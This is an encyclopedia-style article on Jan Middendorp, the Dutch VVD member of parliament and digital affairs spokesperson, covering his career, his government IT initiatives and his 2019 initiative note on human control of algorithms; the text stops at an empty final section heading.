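# Jan Middendorp: VVD member of the Dutch Tweede Kamer and digital affairs spokesperson

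## Career before, during and after parliament

Jan Middendorp (born 26 December 1975) is a Dutch former banker and politician. From March 2017 to March 2021 he sat in the Tweede Kamer, the directly elected lower house of the Dutch parliament, for the People's Party for Freedom and Democracy (VVD), and was the party's spokesperson on digital affairs. The VVD, a conservative-liberal party, was then the largest party in the chamber, and its leader, Mark Rutte, was prime minister. The most notable part of Middendorp's record is the plan he put to the Tweede Kamer in 2019 for keeping algorithms under human control. At the time, neither the Netherlands nor the European Union had a general law on artificial intelligence.

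### How the Tweede Kamer works

The Tweede Kamer has 150 seats, and no member represents a district. Voters fill the seats by party-list proportional representation under the D'Hondt method, according to Wikipedia's *House of Representatives (Netherlands)*. Each voter marks one name on one party's list. The electoral authorities total each party's votes nationwide and then, in effect, hand out the seats one at a time. Each seat goes to the party with the highest *v*/(*s* + 1), where *v* is the party's votes and *s* is the number of seats it has so far.

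The order of the list mostly decides which candidates get a party's seats. A candidate far down the list can still get one by winning personal votes equal to at least a quarter of the votes needed for one seat. The Tweede Kamer's *Afscheid vertrekkende leden* (2021), the verbatim report of Speaker Khadija Arib's farewell to 69 departing members, records that Lisa Westerveld of the green party GroenLinks had just won her seat that way. There are no by-elections, so when a member leaves mid-term, the next willing candidate on the list takes the seat.

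Each parliamentary party in the Tweede Kamer divides the subjects of government among its members. Each member acts as the party's spokesperson on their assigned subjects, reading ministers' letters, speaking in debates and advising colleagues how to vote. Much of this happens in committees, most of which follow one ministry. A committee can call the responsible minister or state secretary (a junior minister) to a public debate, and a clerk's office publishes a full transcript.

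Members have several instruments, some much stronger than others. A member can use an amendment to change the text of a bill, and the change becomes law if the bill passes. A motion is a short text in which the Tweede Kamer asks the government to do something. It has no legal force, so a minister can decline to carry it out and take the political consequences. Motions are easy to write, and there are a great many of them. Sven Koopmans, a VVD member who entered parliament at the same time as Middendorp, complained in an opinion piece about a "drizzle" of motions against wrongs in the outside world.

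Middendorp chose to present his plan on algorithms as an initiative note (*initiatiefnota*), a policy paper in which a member sets out a problem and puts proposals to the Tweede Kamer. The cabinet normally answers in writing, and a committee debates the note. The proposals lead to action only if the cabinet takes them up or a majority presses for them. Members can also write their own bills, but that takes much longer.

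### From geology to banking to the VVD

Most of what is on record about Middendorp's earlier life comes from Middendorp himself. Before the 2017 election, the VVD sent its members a consultation paper in which the candidates for the Tweede Kamer introduced themselves. Middendorp wrote that he had grown up in Amsterdam and the east of Groningen province, and that he had a master's degree in economics, with distinction, and another in geology. He had worked in business for sixteen years, since about 2000, and listed the banks SNS Bank, Rothschild and ABN AMRO as employers. He gave no dates for these jobs and did not say what kind of banking he did.

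He had been a member of the VVD since 2006. He had written for *Liberaal Reveil*, the journal of the party's think tank, and in 2015 he had taken the *Topkadertraining*, a course at the VVD's training institute for people seeking senior political posts.

Middendorp's curriculum vitae lists him as coordinator of Niet Nix, a group of young people who wanted to reform the PvdA, the Dutch Labour Party, in the second half of the 1990s. He included the position although the form asked for those held since 2006. In her farewell speech, the PvdA politician Arib told the Tweede Kamer that Middendorp came from a PvdA home and that she knew him from Niet Nix. She said he had stayed close to the people he worked with there, including Erik van Bruggen, one of the group's founders. She described him as combining social commitment with a sober outlook, and said his liberal views came later.

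Middendorp did not explain in his statement to the VVD's members why he had changed parties. He gave ordinary liberal reasons for going into politics. He said he owed what he was to good education, hard work and the chances he had been given, and he wanted a country in which anyone could realise their ambitions by studying, starting a business and taking risks. He called sound public finances and a government that wastes no money crucial if the Netherlands was to grow again after the financial crisis. He did not mention computers, data or algorithms. His remark about wasted money came closest to his later subject, since failed government IT projects would become one of his main concerns.

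He was also new to public office. Eleven of the thirteen candidates in places 26 to 38 of the consultation paper had been members of parliament, aldermen or members of a municipal or provincial council. The exceptions were Middendorp and Koopmans. Koopmans had been a mediator for the United Nations and a political adviser for the European Union.

### Thirty-fourth on a list that won 33 seats

The VVD had provisionally put Middendorp in 34th place, and members could vote to change the order. Some candidates campaigned to move up, including Judith Tielen, who was 38th and asked members to lift her into the top thirty. In the official list of candidates, published in the government gazette as Staatscourant's *Kandidatenlijsten verkiezing van de leden van de Tweede Kamer der Staten-Generaal* (2017), everyone from number 26 to number 38, including Middendorp and Tielen, kept the place the party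 had first given them.

In the election of 15 March 2017, the VVD won 33 seats (Tweede Kamer, 2017), one too few for the candidate in 34th place on its list.

Middendorp probably got his seat because Sjoerd Potters, who was above him on the list at number 31, did not take his. Potters was a sitting member and had won re-election on paper, but in its report on the new members' credentials, the Tweede Kamer (2017) counted him among the departing members and Middendorp among the incoming ones. Potters was about to become mayor of De Bilt, a town near Utrecht, according to a report by the broadcaster NOS cited in Wikipedia's *List of members of the House of Representatives of the Netherlands, 2017–present*. The other 33 people among the first 34 names on the list all took seats.

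Had Potters stayed, Middendorp would have entered the Tweede Kamer about half a year later, when another VVD member, Pieter Duisenberg, gave up his seat on 6 September 2017. Roald van der Linde, number 35 on the party's list, took that seat the next day instead (Tweede Kamer, 2017). More places came free in October, when Rutte and other VVD members left the Tweede Kamer to serve in the new cabinet, because Dutch law does not let them do both. By September 2020 the party had reached number 51 on its list.

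On 21 March 2017 the chair of the central electoral committee declared the new members appointed. The next day the outgoing Tweede Kamer checked their age, Dutch nationality, right to vote and whether they held any post barred to members. The Tweede Kamer's *Commissie geloofsbrieven* (2017) covers that sitting, at which the committee in charge also complained about miscounts and crowding at polling stations. The new members took their seats on 23 March, and Middendorp served the full four-year term.

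### Committee work and portfolios

Middendorp mainly worked in the committee for the Interior. Debates on digitalisation usually took place in this committee because the Ministry of the Interior coordinates the digital side of Dutch government, so the spokespersons on the subject met repeatedly.

Five members of the Tweede Kamer, including the chair, attended a 2020 debate on digitalisation held under pandemic distancing rules. Middendorp spoke for the VVD. The others were Chris van Dam of the Christian Democratic CDA, Nevin Özütok of GroenLinks, Kees Verhoeven of the social-liberal D66 and the chair, Erik Ziengs, also of the VVD. Raymond Knops, the state secretary for the Interior, attended for the government. Five members also attended a later debate held jointly with the Justice committee. Harry van der Molen had replaced Van Dam for the CDA, and Sander Dekker, the minister for Legal Protection,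 joined Knops. A handful of the 150 members therefore did the detailed work, and a well-prepared spokesperson could have more influence on the subject than his place on the party list would suggest.

As digital affairs spokesperson, Middendorp dealt with both the government's own computer systems and the wider effects of technology. The IT magazine Computable reported that he proposed a national inspectorate for digitalisation. He held the portfolio while a Temporary Committee on the Digital Future was studying how parliament should deal with the subject. Arib said he had taken up the fight against the harmful effects of algorithms, such as disinformation and discrimination. He wanted better checks on algorithms, with companies and public bodies also bearing responsibility and the Netherlands taking its own position in Brussels.

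Arib also said that he would find out how a matter stood and talk to experts before putting it on the agenda, and that he was not driven by the day's news. Although this was a farewell speech and she said something kind about everyone that day, her description is specific and fits a member who spent his effort on a policy paper.

Middendorp's other visible subject was the renovation of the Binnenhof, the medieval complex in The Hague where parliament sits. The work was expected to be long and expensive. Much of the paperwork was secret, and Middendorp argued for more openness. He tabled several motions, some of them with opposition parties, which is unusual for a member of a governing party. In one he called on the Rijksvastgoedbedrijf, the agency that manages the state's buildings, to publish documents about the renovation. The motions on openness passed, though this did not guarantee that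 the government would act on them. Arib, who as Speaker had a direct interest in the building, added that the government now also had to carry them out, and that she had needed to get this off her chest.

Shortly before he left, the IT sector chose Middendorp as IT politician of the year. Arib joked that he had pushed Verhoeven off his throne, though a few minutes later she told Martin Wörsdörfer, another VVD member, that he had won after Verhoeven and before Middendorp. If she had the order right, VVD members won the title twice in a row.

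### Departure in 2021

The next election ended on 17 March 2021. In its report on the new members' credentials, the Tweede Kamer (2021) named Middendorp among those whose seats had become vacant. He attended the farewell sitting on 30 March, and the new members took over the following day.

Arib opened that sitting by saying that some of the 69 had decided to stop, others had not received a place on their party's list and the rest had lost their seats at the election. She did not say which applied to Middendorp. She said she understood his wish to stop at such a high point, but the official report records laughter, so the remark is weak evidence that he chose to leave. The sources found so far do not show whether he stood again, why he left or what work he has done since.

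Several members who had worked on digital affairs left parliament at the same time as Middendorp. Verhoeven, who was also leaving, told the news site IO+ that Middendorp, Van Dam, Kathalijne Buitenweg of GroenLinks and Ronald van Raak of the Socialist Party had all helped to get digital technology on the agenda, and that "a lot of knowledge is disappearing from the House of Representatives." He was encouraged by the creation of a separate committee for digital affairs, and thought politicians in general had become more aware of technology's effects on society. Attendance lists support his concern about lost knowledge. All five members at the 2020 debate with Knops had left by April 2021, and only Van der Molen remained of the five at the later debate.

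## Work on government IT and parliament's digital committee

Besides his plan for algorithms, Middendorp worked on failing government IT projects, people's control over their personal data, and the way the Tweede Kamer dealt with digital policy. He had the most success with the last of these, and the Tweede Kamer now has a standing committee for digital policy. The cabinet rejected the national IT inspectorate he wanted but announced some similar measures.

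### A national inspectorate for digitalisation

Middendorp began asking for more coordination in his first year. In November 2017, he and Van der Molen argued in *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Middendorp en Van der Molen* (2017) that the government needed unity in its digital work, and they asked for a plan. A year later he wanted a Rijksinspectie Digitalisering (national inspectorate for digitalisation).

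Middendorp wanted the Ministry of the Interior to have a group of IT experts modelled on the Inspectie der Rijksfinanciën, a group at the Ministry of Finance whose experts monitor other ministries and share their knowledge. Through the Inspectie, the Ministry of Finance is involved in budgets across the government.

Computable reported that Middendorp, speaking on the radio station BNR, described a kind of "A-team" of IT specialists who would move from ministry to ministry and share knowledge. They would work on short projects in short cycles, following the example of the commercial IT sector. The usual argument for short cycles is that a team finds out whether a system works before it has spent most of the money. Middendorp thought the variety would attract IT specialists, and he expected the costs to be modest because the government could do a lot with its existing staff.

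Several readers who commented under the article were scathing. One doubted that a single body could both point out other people's mistakes and do the work itself, and another said its staff would end up inspecting their own work. Readers also asked what it would add to the Bureau ICT-toetsing (BIT), an office the cabinet created in 2015 to review large IT projects. One thought short cycles were hopeless for an organisation like the tax service, with thousands of staff and laws that keep changing. Although these were only readers' comments, the objection about the double role is serious, because an inspector who has helped to build a system has a reason to judge it kindly.

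In his first motion on the subject, Middendorp (2018) asked the government to study how it could set up the inspectorate. He then reworded the motion to ask whether this could be done and, if so, how (Middendorp, 2018). The Tweede Kamer adopted the reworded motion in October 2018. According to Computable (2018), the results were due before the Interior ministry's annual report came out in May 2019.

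The study took until November. State secretary Knops wanted to have it alongside a policy review of the BIT before he decided on that office's future. Two consultants from ABDTOPConsult, a group of senior civil servants who advise the government, carried out the study. Leeftink and Nijboer (2019), in *IV en overheid*, found that most government organisations had no systematic picture of their own IT, including what their systems could do, how long they would last and what maintenance they needed. Three-quarters of IT spending went on maintenance and management, but the BIT and the government's public dashboard covered only new projects. In 40% of the projects the BIT had examined, the organisation had decided to replace a system without a sound analysis of the problem. Ministries also tended to consult their chief information officers (CIOs) too late, after working out a policy.

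Leeftink and Nijboer wrote that IT projects, like big infrastructure projects, would sometimes run late or over budget even if the government followed all their advice.

They advised against a separate inspectorate, and the cabinet agreed on 20 December 2019 in a letter from the minister of the Interior (Ministerie van BZK, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2019). The minister mainly argued that because almost everything a ministry does involves IT, the minister in charge of a policy must also be in charge of its IT. The cabinet would therefore strengthen the CIOs in the ministries and the central government CIO, and make the BIT permanent.

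Some of the measures the minister announced came close to what Middendorp had asked for. CIO Flex, a pool of highly qualified IT specialists, resembled his A-team, except that the specialists would come only when the CIOs' offices or the BIT requested them. The BIT would become an independent advisory body with a basis in law, and the Tweede Kamer would be able to ask it directly for a review. Keeping the BIT separate from the pool also addressed the objection about people inspecting their own work.

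Middendorp's contribution to this is harder to judge. His motion led to the study, but the minister had already planned several of the measures, and two other reviews also found the BIT useful.

Shortly before the cabinet answered, Middendorp extended the comparison with public finance in *Motie van het lid Middendorp* (2019), pointing out that budget management had a legal basis in the Comptabiliteitswet (Government Accounts Act). Leeftink and Nijboer also liked the comparison, with some reservations. They recommended that every ministry send parliament a multi-year IT plan with its budget each September, and that the Interior minister add an overview for the whole government. The minister supported the idea but left the details for later.

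The Dutch Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur is the renamed telecoms regulator, not the body Middendorp proposed.

### Online identity and personal data

In 2018 Middendorp and Verhoeven of D66 wrote an initiative note on online identity and *regie op persoonsgegevens*, the Dutch policy term for people's control over their personal data. The note led to an amendment to the Digital Government Act (Wet digitale overheid), which was still a bill at the time. The bill contained general rules for electronic dealings with public bodies and for the digital systems those bodies share.

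The Tweede Kamer's *Update vereist* (2020), the report of the Temporary Committee on the Digital Future, lists eight initiative notes on digital subjects from 2016 to 2019, two of which Middendorp wrote, alone or with Verhoeven. The committee thought the Tweede Kamer did too little to steer regulation. MPs mostly asked the cabinet for plans, studies and overviews, and when they set a clear direction, the government was slow to follow. The committee presented the identity note as an exception, because the amendment had turned the note's proposals on government innovation into legislation. Both of the note's writers sat on the committee, so they were partly judging their own work.

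In June 2020 the Interior committee asked what the amendment did. The reply in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2020) was only that proposals from the Tweede Kamer had been included in an act, with a reference to the text of the amendment. The Eerste Kamer, the upper house, did not approve the Digital Government Act until 2023, so the 2020 reply does not settle whether the amendment remained in the law now in force.

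In the debate on the same bill, Middendorp also raised the problem that businesses had to pay for a login such as eHerkenning to file their tax returns online. In February 2020 he called it wrong in principle to pay for filing a tax return and asked the cabinet to make it free for businesses again (*Motie van het lid Middendorp c.s*, 2020).

### The Temporary Committee on the Digital Future

By then Middendorp was also taking part in an inquiry into the Tweede Kamer itself. He had started it with Verhoeven, Buitenweg of GroenLinks and Van Dam of the CDA. Buitenweg, Van Dam and colleagues (2019) wrote the research proposal, which the Presidium, the Tweede Kamer's governing board, discussed in April 2019. On 4 June the Tweede Kamer adopted a motion by Verhoeven, Middendorp and colleagues (2019) in favour of an inquiry into how it could learn more about digitalisation and gain more control over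 it. On 2 July it set up the Temporary Committee.

The committee's seven members came from both the coalition and the opposition. Buitenweg was chair and Verhoeven was vice-chair. The other members were Middendorp, Van Dam, Danai van Weerdenburg of the radical-right PVV, Farid Azarkan of DENK and Gerrit Jan van Otterloo of the pensioners' party 50Plus.

The committee commissioned three studies. Radboud University reviewed ten years of parliamentary debate on digital subjects. Utrecht University examined individual cases, including 5G and the police's use of number-plate cameras. The Rathenau Instituut, which studies technology and society, compared ten countries and then looked closely at parliaments in Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and Norway. The committee also held public hearings, visited Brussels and received Margrethe Vestager, the European commissioner for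 digital policy. The pandemic prevented planned talks with two Dutch ministers.

Middendorp chaired the hearing of 2 March 2020 with business organisations and the trade union federation FNV. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een rondetafelgesprek* (2020) gives a good idea of how he worked.

Beers, chief executive of the start-up organisation Techleap, said that politicians turned to rules too quickly and lacked a vision of what they wanted. Middendorp asked him which rules they should spend less time on. He also asked how much the Netherlands should leave to Europe, saying that someone else would then be in control.

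Lotte de Bruijn of the trade association NLdigital wanted digitalisation on the agenda at the highest level, as in a company's boardroom. Middendorp replied that the boardroom was, if anything, the cabinet rather than the Tweede Kamer, and that the committee needed advice for parliament. Van Dam admired how deeply Middendorp went into artificial intelligence but wondered which voters could still follow him.

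The committee's main finding was that the Tweede Kamer dealt with digitalisation in fragments. On 8 October 2019, the cabinet sent three letters about artificial intelligence from three ministries, which went to three committees with different spokespersons. Which committee received a subject also tended to affect which risks members discussed. In the number-plate case, members argued about how long the police could keep the data and hardly discussed whether the cameras were desirable.

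European policy was another weak spot. As an example, the committee cited a motion in which Middendorp asked for the cabinet's position on the Digital Services Act, the EU's planned rules for online services, before the European Commission published its proposal. He also asked where other member states stood. The cabinet answered both requests in May and June 2020.

In its report of 28 May 2020, the committee advised the Tweede Kamer to set up a standing Committee on Digital Affairs after the next election. The new committee would draw up a yearly research agenda, help other committees with digital subjects, watch for gaps in law and supervision, and follow European proposals from an early stage.

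### Doubts about a standing committee

The Interior committee asked whether every broad theme would now need its own committee, and why digitalisation deserved one more than privacy or discrimination. The Temporary Committee compared digitalisation with finance and European policy, which come up in every committee but also have their own committees for the larger questions.

Germany's Bundestag had had a digital committee for years, but it dealt with four ministries and had less standing than committees with their own ministry, which usually took the lead on important bills. The Netherlands had no digital ministry either. The Temporary Committee thought the Tweede Kamer could prevent the same problem by choosing one minister or state secretary as the new committee's main counterpart. This gave the committee someone to question, but could not give that person any power over other ministries.

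Computable asked its readers whether a standing committee would prevent new government IT fiascos. One reader thought such failures were part of digitalisation, and another wondered which minister the committee would deal with. The Temporary Committee wanted better debates and better-informed members, and had not claimed that a standing committee would prevent failures. Those improvements may help parliament spot a bad plan sooner, but ministries and agencies still have to build the systems.

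### The Committee on Digital Affairs at work

The Tweede Kamer set up the standing committee after the 2021 election, when Middendorp had already left. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2023) shows the committee working as the Temporary Committee had intended. Members questioned two ministers and a state secretary from three ministries together about the digital side of their annual accounts. One of the three, Alexandra van Huffelen, had digitalisation in her title.

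Five members attended a similar meeting on 30 June 2025, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2025). The cabinet had fallen, but the Tweede Kamer had agreed that work on digital policy could continue. Barbara Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA, the longest-serving member, praised the cooperation between coalition and opposition in the committee but was much less happy with the government. Outside contractors made up 48% of IT staff at Logius and 52% at DICTU, two government IT organisations, which does not fit well with Middendorp's hope of doing a lot with existing staff. Kathmann also said that successive state secretaries for digitalisation had big ambitions they could not push through, and she wanted a full minister. Her criticism, which came from the opposition, describes much the same weakness as in Germany.

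Jesse Six Dijkstra of the centrist NSC had similar trouble getting ministries to act. The Tweede Kamer had asked every ministry for a plan to enter its algorithms in the public register, and he named ten that had not sent one. He also pressed the cabinet to carry out a motion it had advised against, which called for at least 30% of government data to be on an autonomous cloud from 2029 so that the state would depend less on large technology companies.

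At the same meeting, Martijn Buijsse of the VVD and Kathmann stated in *Motie van het de leden Buijsse en Kathmann* (2025) that the committee had no budget showing what the whole government spent on digitalisation. Ministries did not record this spending in a standard way, so nobody could compile an overview and the Tweede Kamer could not check the spending properly. In 2019, Leeftink and Nijboer had recommended yearly IT plans and a government-wide overview in the study that resulted from Middendorp's motion.

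## The 2019 proposal for human control of algorithms

In his *Geleidende brief* (2019), a covering letter dated 29 May, Middendorp offered the Tweede Kamer an eleven-page initiative note, *Menselijke grip op algoritmen* (2019), or "human control of algorithms". He thought the Netherlands should make full use of algorithms without leaving people at their mercy in what he called a digital jungle. He wanted organisations to tell the public more about the algorithms they use, and a supervisory authority to examine the results. He opposed the stricter options of making organisations publish their code and having the authorities approve every algorithm beforehand.

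Five parties, including his own, sent Middendorp written questions in September 2019, collected in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2019). The official publication of his answers, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020), contains the wrong text. According to its heading, he replied by letter on 10 June 2020, but the answers below it are the cabinet's and concern the European Commission's White Paper on artificial intelligence. They respond to questions that the committee for Economic Affairs had put to a state secretary, as the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020) shows. The publication therefore does not record how Middendorp answered the objections described below.

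### Algorithms and their harms

Middendorp defined algorithms as instructions, given in advance, that make decisions automatically, with or without human involvement. Such an algorithm uses data, often personal data, in a digital system to reach a decision or measure that has an impact on people. He illustrated this with *boerenkoolstamppot*, a Dutch dish of mashed potato and kale. The potatoes and kale are the input, the recipe is the algorithm and the mash is the output. The impact is that the mash is easier to digest than the separate ingredients.

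Middendorp used the term "artificial intelligence" only for algorithms that learn, whose rules can change over time without human influence, and not for those that keep to fixed rules.

CDA members found the definition too broad because nearly every digital system contains a simple algorithm, and they asked which algorithms he meant when he called for more control. Middendorp wrote that millions of algorithms ran in household appliances and computers, and that the great majority did good. His definition does not distinguish a washing machine's program from one that refuses people benefits, so someone still has to judge how much impact each algorithm has.

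Middendorp named five possible harms: dehumanisation, discrimination, less freedom of choice, unequal opportunities and loss of privacy. An online bookshop's algorithm might steer a customer towards anti-vaccination books. A computer rather than a doctor might decide to stop a patient's treatment, or a hidden selection mechanism might reject a woman for a government job. These are everyday automated decisions, and he did not discuss catastrophic risk from AI. He included companies as well as the state because he thought the big technology firms now had at least as much access to personal data as governments.

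D66 members thought he had overlooked the data, which they called a big omission. A program that learns from biased or outdated examples can discriminate even if nobody wrote a discriminatory rule. The criticism was partly right, because his supervision scheme does not specifically require organisations to report on the data they use. But his definition does include data, and he wanted more openness about it.

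His proposals had four strands: cooperation on policy, public awareness, tools for individuals, and supervision.

### Cooperation and the plans in Amsterdam

Middendorp wanted the national government to take the lead, because otherwise the EU and the municipalities would each make their own rules. He proposed a national partnership of businesses, civil-society organisations and people with practical experience, and a knowledge centre where the different levels of government could exchange ideas. He also wanted the Netherlands to build up its own expertise so that it could negotiate from a strong position in Brussels. He feared that EU rules written for multinationals would also hurt small businesses such as the local bakery.

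Middendorp used Amsterdam as an example of what could go wrong. On 25 March 2019 he and another member, Van den Bosch, had submitted written questions headed "Amsterdam wants fair computers in the city". In the note he wrote that some municipalities wanted to check in advance all the algorithms that they and third parties used, which would involve permits for small businesses, among others. He called this unworkable because politicians would have to revise the algorithms every time an election changed the balance of power.

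This is a good argument against letting local politicians decide how an algorithm should weigh freedom against equality, the kind of choice Middendorp had in mind, but a weaker one against advance checks in general. Building rules also change with political majorities, yet municipalities apply them before construction starts. An independent office could apply national standards without starting again after each local election. CDA members doubted that the national framework he wanted instead would be free of ideological choices.

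### Why he opposed compulsory publication of code

Other members had been pressing for more openness for some time. In a Tweede Kamer debate during the 2017–2018 session, Buitenweg said that people must be able to follow the government's decisions and that "the computer says no" could not be an answer. Middendorp disliked that answer as much as she did but did not think compulsory publication of all code and data was the solution.

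He gave four reasons. Publication could endanger security and privacy. It could force companies to share commercially sensitive information, which would hold back innovation. People who knew exactly how a public body applied its rules could find ways around them. And when an algorithm used AI, people would learn little from its publication.

He did not explain the last point, but the cabinet made a similar one in its 2020 answers to the Tweede Kamer. Even experts may be unable to tell from the technical details how a complex machine-learning model reaches its results. The cabinet thought a plain-language explanation often informed the public better. It did see value in open code for developers, and its rule for the government's own software was "open, unless" there were good reasons for secrecy.

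Middendorp proposed meaningful transparency as an alternative. Organisations would tell people that an algorithm had played a part and what its output was based on, possibly with a simplified explanation or a drawing. He pointed out that a public body's computer-generated decision already had to meet the same legal requirements as one made by officials, and that a court could annul it if the body could not explain how it was made. With more explanation, experts could recalculate the outcome and courts could gradually clarify the old rules.

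GroenLinks members assumed that the company itself would write the simplified version, and worried that it could leave out crucial information. They asked how experts could then look for discrimination in the algorithm. SP members asked who would have to prove that information was commercially sensitive, and whether fighting inequality did not matter more than a company's competitive position.

Middendorp's reasons mostly concern making the code public. A supervisor bound to secrecy could read it without giving away trade secrets or helping anyone evade the rules. For disputes with the government, the SP members raised the similar possibility of a "special advocate" who could inspect the algorithm and data on a citizen's behalf but not pass the information on. Middendorp did not say whether his supervisor could demand to see the code, and without that power the GroenLinks objection is hard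 to answer.

Middendorp proposed telling people "where possible" that an algorithm had played a part in a decision. Both parties also asked when this would be impossible. The SP members added that people can hardly complain about an algorithm if they do not know it was used.

### Green, yellow and red passports

Middendorp wanted schools to teach children about algorithms from a young age, and he asked for special attention to judges' knowledge of them. He also wanted the government to encourage businesses to develop quality marks, rating systems and "algorithm checkers", such as apps that show which algorithms are running on a phone. A new app might carry a five-star privacy rating based on users' reactions.

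His most unusual idea was an online passport in three colours, which built on his earlier note with Verhoeven about online identity. The holder of a green passport would accept the terms of services that use algorithms. A yellow passport would exclude certain algorithms, and a red one would exclude all algorithms that use the holder's personal data. He called this a simplified example, and there could be more than three options. The main aim was to let people state their wishes once, instead of accepting cookies and long user agreements on every website.

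Middendorp acknowledged that people with a red passport might be unable to use many innovative services. GroenLinks members asked whether that was still a free choice, and SP members thought nobody should lose access to a service for refusing. D66 members asked whether companies could turn away people with a certain passport colour, and how the plan related to the GDPR, the EU regulation on personal data. Middendorp's note gives only a partial answer, that smaller competitors should have room to offer alternatives.

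The green passport also has a legal problem, because the GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, and a person who accepts the terms of all services in advance does not yet know what they are agreeing to. A red passport fits the law more easily because it is a general refusal.

### How the supervision would work

Middendorp objected to approving all algorithms in advance mainly on practical grounds. Their number was huge and growing fast, nobody could set out future developments beforehand, and self-learning algorithms could change after approval. Assessing every possible outcome would take enormous manpower and, he added in a footnote, a "super-algorithm".

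He preferred to combine risk management from the financial sector, where he had worked, with the existing system of annual reports. The scheme had three steps:

1. Organisations that use algorithms would report on their high-risk algorithms, the possible risks to people, their internal controls and the results the algorithms produced.
2. Outside parties such as accountants would look on. They could issue something like the "in control" statements they already provided with annual reports.
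3. A public supervisor specialising in algorithms would enforce the reporting, share knowledge within government and, in the extreme case, step in.

Existing regulators would keep their powers, and the new one would cover the areas where their work overlapped, such as privacy and consumer protection. A government taskforce would work out the details, and Middendorp suggested looking at what his proposed Rijksinspectie Digitalisering could contribute.

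This example shows what the scheme would detect and when. Suppose a ministry starts using a program in January 2020 to choose which job applicants to interview. The program was trained on earlier appointments and favours people who have held senior posts without a break. It has no information about applicants' sex. During the year, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the program selects 200 of the men and 100 of the women.

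In its answers to the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet described a model that predicts pay from job level and seniority. Such a model can disadvantage women because they have generally worked at lower levels than men.

The ministry would first have to recognise its program as high-risk. Middendorp asked for special attention to economic, security and privacy risks here and did not mention discrimination, though missing out on a job would presumably count as an economic risk. In May 2021 the ministry would describe the program, its risks, its controls and its results in the annual report. Readers would see that the program had selected 20% of the men and 10% of the women if the report gave separate figures for each, but not if it gave only the total of 300 interviews for 2,000 applicants.

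An accountant might ask for the missing breakdown, and the supervisor could insist on it. By then the ministry would have used the program for sixteen months. It could correct the program but could not easily give the jobs to the women it had turned away. Applicants who knew about the program might complain sooner, but a single rejected woman could not see the pattern across 2,000 applications.

The example also shows the strength of Middendorp's approach. An inspector who read the program's rules before launch would find no mention of sex, but the results clearly differ between men and women. Annual reports could also reveal problems that arise only after a self-learning program has changed.

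But the ministry could also have looked at results before launch by running the program on a few thousand old applications. Middendorp treated advance checks as an attempt to predict every outcome of every algorithm, which is impossible. Testing a few high-risk algorithms on past cases is feasible and would fit his own principle of selecting by risk. The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed advance assessment only for high-risk AI, and GroenLinks members supported this in their questions about the paper.

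D66 members asked whether companies would have to report as well as public bodies, to whom, and what would happen if they refused. They feared that three layers would bring overlap and bureaucracy, and asked why Middendorp had not chosen one independent authority. The note covers companies, since it uses annual reporting by listed firms as one of its models, but it sets out no penalties.

Middendorp expected the supervisor to be a small organisation. SP members asked how it could monitor an endless number of algorithms, and whether it would need its own algorithms to do this. Selecting algorithms by risk would reduce the work, but the supervisor would then depend on organisations to identify their own risky algorithms. CDA members doubted that the plans would cost nothing. Middendorp had in fact allowed for some staff costs, but he gave no estimate.

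### What the GDPR allows

Middendorp concluded that the GDPR already barred organisations from using algorithms that work with AI or that no longer allow human control. He quoted Article 22(1), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. He also read Article 12 as banning untraceable "black box" processing.

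This goes too far. Article 22 does not mention AI and applies equally to programs with fixed rules. It also covers only decisions made without real human involvement, so it generally does not apply when an official seriously weighs a program's advice before deciding.

The second paragraph, which Middendorp did not quote, makes exceptions for fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the case of a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data. Article 12 covers how organisations must inform people and contains no general ban on opaque models.

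Middendorp's reading is also hard to reconcile with one of his own sources. His statement that about half of public bodies used algorithms came from *Verkennend onderzoek naar het gebruik van algoritmen binnen overheidsorganisaties*, a 2018 survey by the Dutch statistics office, CBS. Among the bodies that used algorithms in their main work, algorithms that had learned from past cases were more common than algorithms with rules written by people. Middendorp could hardly have meant that all the learned algorithms were illegal, since he designed his proposed supervision partly to deal with them.

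In December 2020 a minister told the Eerste Kamer, more cautiously, that the GDPR and Dutch administrative law required self-learning algorithms to be explainable "in certain cases". Article 22 of the GDPR was still at issue in a 2025 Tweede Kamer debate, recorded in *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*. Six Dijkstra asked the government whether a category of its algorithms met the legal requirements, including the data protection authority's reading of that article.

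The error does not undermine his proposal, since a weaker GDPR, if anything, strengthens the case for extra supervision. CDA and GroenLinks members had asked what a new supervisor could do that the data protection authority could not. One possible reply, suggested by the cabinet's 2020 answers about the White Paper, is that the GDPR does not apply to AI systems that use no personal data, even though they can still affect people's fundamental rights.

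The CDA members also asked whether people should always be able to have a human look at their case and, if so, why the note left this out. The omission is surprising in a plan about human control. Middendorp wanted people to understand automated decisions and a supervisor to oversee them, but he did not propose a general right to have a person reconsider such a decision.

### The motion with Drost

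Three weeks after presenting the note, Middendorp tried to get some of its ideas into government policy. The cabinet was working on a guideline for public bodies that use algorithms and on a proposal for supervising them. On 20 June 2019, during a debate on the Interior ministry's annual report, he tabled a motion with Nico Drost of the ChristenUnie, a small Christian party in the coalition.

Middendorp and Drost (2019), in *Motie van de leden Middendorp en Drost*, asked the government to include four things in the guideline: risk-based selection, internal risk control, reporting to the public, and room for innovation in public services. They also asked it to give explicit weight to the results of algorithms when working out the supervision. They referred to warnings from the Raad van State, the government's highest advisory body, about negative and sometimes unexpected consequences for people.

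Computable reported that Verhoeven and Van der Molen, whose parties were also in the coalition, called in a motion for stricter rules and a body to decide when the use of an algorithm was legitimate. Verhoeven complained that algorithms were spreading unchecked through the government and that nobody kept a central record of them. This was also a problem for Middendorp's approach, because a supervisor cannot examine the results of algorithms that nobody has reported.

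The motion with Drost was much narrower than the note. It applied only to the government's own algorithms, and it did not mention companies, accountants or a separate supervisor.

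## The cabinet's answer and what became of the proposal

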